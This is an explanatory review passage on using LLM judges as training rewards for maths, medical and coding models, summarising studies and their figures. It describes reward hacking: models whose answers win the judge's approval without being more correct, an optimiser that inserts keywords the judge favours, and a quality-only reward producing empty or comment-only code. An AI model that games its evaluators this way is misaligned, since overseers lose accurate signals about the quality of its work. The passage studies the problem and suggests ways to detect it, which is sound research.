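The model has improved by 12 points, half the 24-point gain in the judge's scores. The judge gives a subtly broken patch the same reward as a good one, so training doesn't favour the good one. Training removes the bad patches that the judge can recognise and leaves those it can't, so agreement measured before training overstates agreement afterwards.

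In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a small model, Qwen3-4B, answer school mathematics problems, judge its answers without an answer key, and train on its own verdicts. Zhou checked the results against a hidden answer key.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the judge | 72% | 94% |
| Actually correct | 21% | 20% |
| False acceptance rate | 65% | 91% |
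| Youden index | 0.31 | 0.06 |

Raw agreement with the answer key, calculated from these figures, fell from about 48% to about 27%. In a control run, Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's approval. Accuracy rose by about three points and the gap between the judge and the answer key barely changed, so rewarding the judge's approval caused the inflation.

Llama and Gemma judges also accepted more of the wrong answers after training, and even a panel that required all three model families to accept an answer passed 55% of the wrong ones. Making the judge commit to its own answer before using the candidate's cut false acceptance from 72% to 1%. That is easy when each problem has one numerical answer. A judge of patches could write its own fix first, but it would still have to decide whether its fix and the candidate's patch do the same thing.

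Zhou's main experiment stopped the model from reasoning before it answered, to keep its accuracy low. The gap between the judge's acceptance rate and true accuracy can't exceed the share of wrong answers. In a test where the model could reason and was right 84% of the time, the gap was only about 9 points. Zhou also tested code, without training on it. A smaller Qwen3 model solved 30% of contest problems but accepted 45% of its own wrong programs, which put its acceptance rate about 28 points above its true success rate. Picking the best of several programs by the judge's score widened this gap.

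Optimising a prompt can exploit a judge too. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automatic optimiser that rewrote an agent's prompt to raise a judge's scores. The judge favoured certain keywords, so the optimiser added an instruction to put them in a standard opening to every explanation. The pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the reasoning did not improve. The team had also tuned a judge's prompt on 15 directories until the judge agreed with human labels 80% of the time, but agreement was 51.9% on the full set of 54 repositories.

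### When the rubric leaves something out

In Google's patch study, people and the judge agreed more when they shared a rubric, but sharing a rubric doesn't prevent the harm from training on an incomplete one. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a medical model trained on rubric scores from a strong judge. Frontier judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. The training judge could apply every written criterion correctly and still reward worse answers, because the rubric didn't cover what had got worse.

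Training also widened disagreement between judges in another medical experiment, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026). A judge from the same family as the training judge passed answers that DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed. This happened on about a quarter of the physicians' criteria before training and nearly half afterward. One answer from the trained model recommended emergency care only after 2,000 characters of other advice. A coding rubric that rewards error handling, tests and documentation could similarly encourage patches that contain all three but are tedious to review.

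### Coding models trained on judges' scores

Results for coding agents are more encouraging, particularly when tests remain part of the reward. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, trained a judge on records of agents' work, labelled by test results. The judge reads the full record and estimates the probability that the patch resolves the issue. They then trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 coding agent with four rewards and tested the resulting agents on separate benchmarks.

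| Reward during training | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and judge | 22.4% | 35.7% | 20.0% | 32.5% |
| Judge only | 20.4% | 33.0% | 18.8% | 31.3% |
| Tests only | 20.0% | 33.3% | 18.5% | 30.0% |
| Poorly calibrated judge | 12.0% | 21.0% | 10.0% | 15.0% |

On SWE-bench Verified, the combined reward reached 54.8%, compared with 51.8% for tests alone. A patch that passed the tests received 1 plus the judge's score, while a finished patch that failed them received just the judge's score. Since that score runs from 0 to 1, the judge could separate patches with the same test result but never rank a failed patch above one that passed.

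The judge-only reward did about as well as tests on the four benchmarks in the table, which is good evidence that training on a judge doesn't always go as badly as in Zhou's experiment. On SWE-bench Verified, it produced faster early gains than tests alone but did less well later in training, which Shum and colleagues tentatively attribute to errors in the judge's scores. The benchmarks measured only whether patches passed tests, so the agent could have learned to write code that maintainers would dislike.

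Shum and colleagues also show that a judge can be good at choosing between patches but fail as a reward for training. Two early versions of their judge were almost equally good at choosing the best of several patches, improving an agent's success rate by 4.7 and 4.5 points. When used as rewards, one led to steady improvement, while training with the other collapsed. The judge that failed in training was less likely to score a successful attempt above a failed one, and its scores were much less reliable as probabilities. Choosing a patch only requires ranking a good one first, but training also uses the scores of all the others.

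A judge can also select training examples without providing a reward. In *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a judge picked the best of several possible next steps as an agent worked on an issue. Its rubric covered following the workflow, gaining information, planning and avoiding errors. The researchers kept an attempt for training only if its final patch passed the tests. The original model solved 28.0% of SWE-bench Verified. Training on 500 attempts chosen by tests alone raised this to 36.6%, and adding the judge raised it to between 39.3% and 42.6%, depending on the set-up.

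A stronger starting model solved 48.0% of issues before training, 46.8% after training with tests alone, and 50.6% after training with the judge. With 500 issues, chance could explain the difference between the two trained models. The judge also saw the golden patch, so some of the gain may come from steering the agent towards a known fix. Huang and colleagues report fewer avoidable errors and shorter attempts, but nobody reviewed the quality of the final code.

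*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, recommends tests as the main reward for resolving issues wherever they are available, supported by other signals. Newer designs often follow this pattern. *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (2026) uses a judge that can inspect the repository and run checks, but it ranks only solutions that already pass the tests. *PrismaCoder* (2026), which trains models to write code for visual output, gives zero to any program that fails to run, regardless of the rubric judge's score.

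### Did people prefer the resulting code?

Researchers rarely have people check the results of training a model with a judge. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a systematic review of ways to improve AI-written code, found no well-documented study that used a learned judge of readability or maintainability as a training reward and then measured those qualities independently. Some researchers use another model as the check. *Leveraging Reward Models for Guiding Code Review Comment Generation* (2025) trained a model to write review comments and used o3-mini to judge whether they were more useful than a baseline's. Since the judges at Beko couldn't predict which comments engineers would act on, o3-mini's preference is weak evidence of usefulness.

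The clearest human check comes from an experiment that rewarded code quality without using an LLM judge. In *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, Robeyns and Aitchison (2025) scored code with static analysers, programs that search code for known weaknesses such as unused variables and unsafe commands. The quality score made up 50% of the reward, tests 30%, and correct formatting 20%. Expert annotators blindly compared solutions from two versions of a small Qwen model, one trained with the quality score and one without. They preferred code from the version trained with it in 78.6% of 159 pairs (95% interval 72% to 84%).

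The same experiment shows that a quality reward can reduce correctness. The share of tests passed rose from 57% to 69% for Qwen and hardly changed for a Llama model, but it fell from 31% to 22% for the smallest model, OLMo 2 1B, even as its quality score improved. The paper's conclusion that correctness didn't suffer therefore doesn't hold for all three models, and the annotators saw only Qwen's code. The outcome can be much worse when the reward doesn't include tests. *Beyond Passing Tests* describes a model that was trained on quality alone and began writing empty code or only comments, which leave little for an analyser to flag.

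*A Note on Code Quality Score* (2025) describes a judge trained on Meta developers' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of AI-written reviews, so it measures the quality of review comments rather than of code. On 200 reviews, half rated up and half rated down, the judge was right 62% of the time (a Youden index of 0.24), compared with 56% for an ordinary Llama model. The sample is too small to show that the training helped. After the review system's release, about 60% of developers' ratings were positive. According to the paper, gains on such a small test set may not carry over to real use.

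Teams can check for this problem during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tests the model on a separate set of prompts every 20 training steps, and both the training judge and a stronger model from a different family grade the answers. A constant gap between their scores may only mean that one is stricter, but a widening gap suggests that the model is learning to tailor its answers to the training judge. The two judges could still share a blind spot, as the three model families did in Zhou's experiment. For code, maintainers could grade a small fresh sample at the same intervals, which would also show whether the training judge still agrees with them on the model's latest patches.
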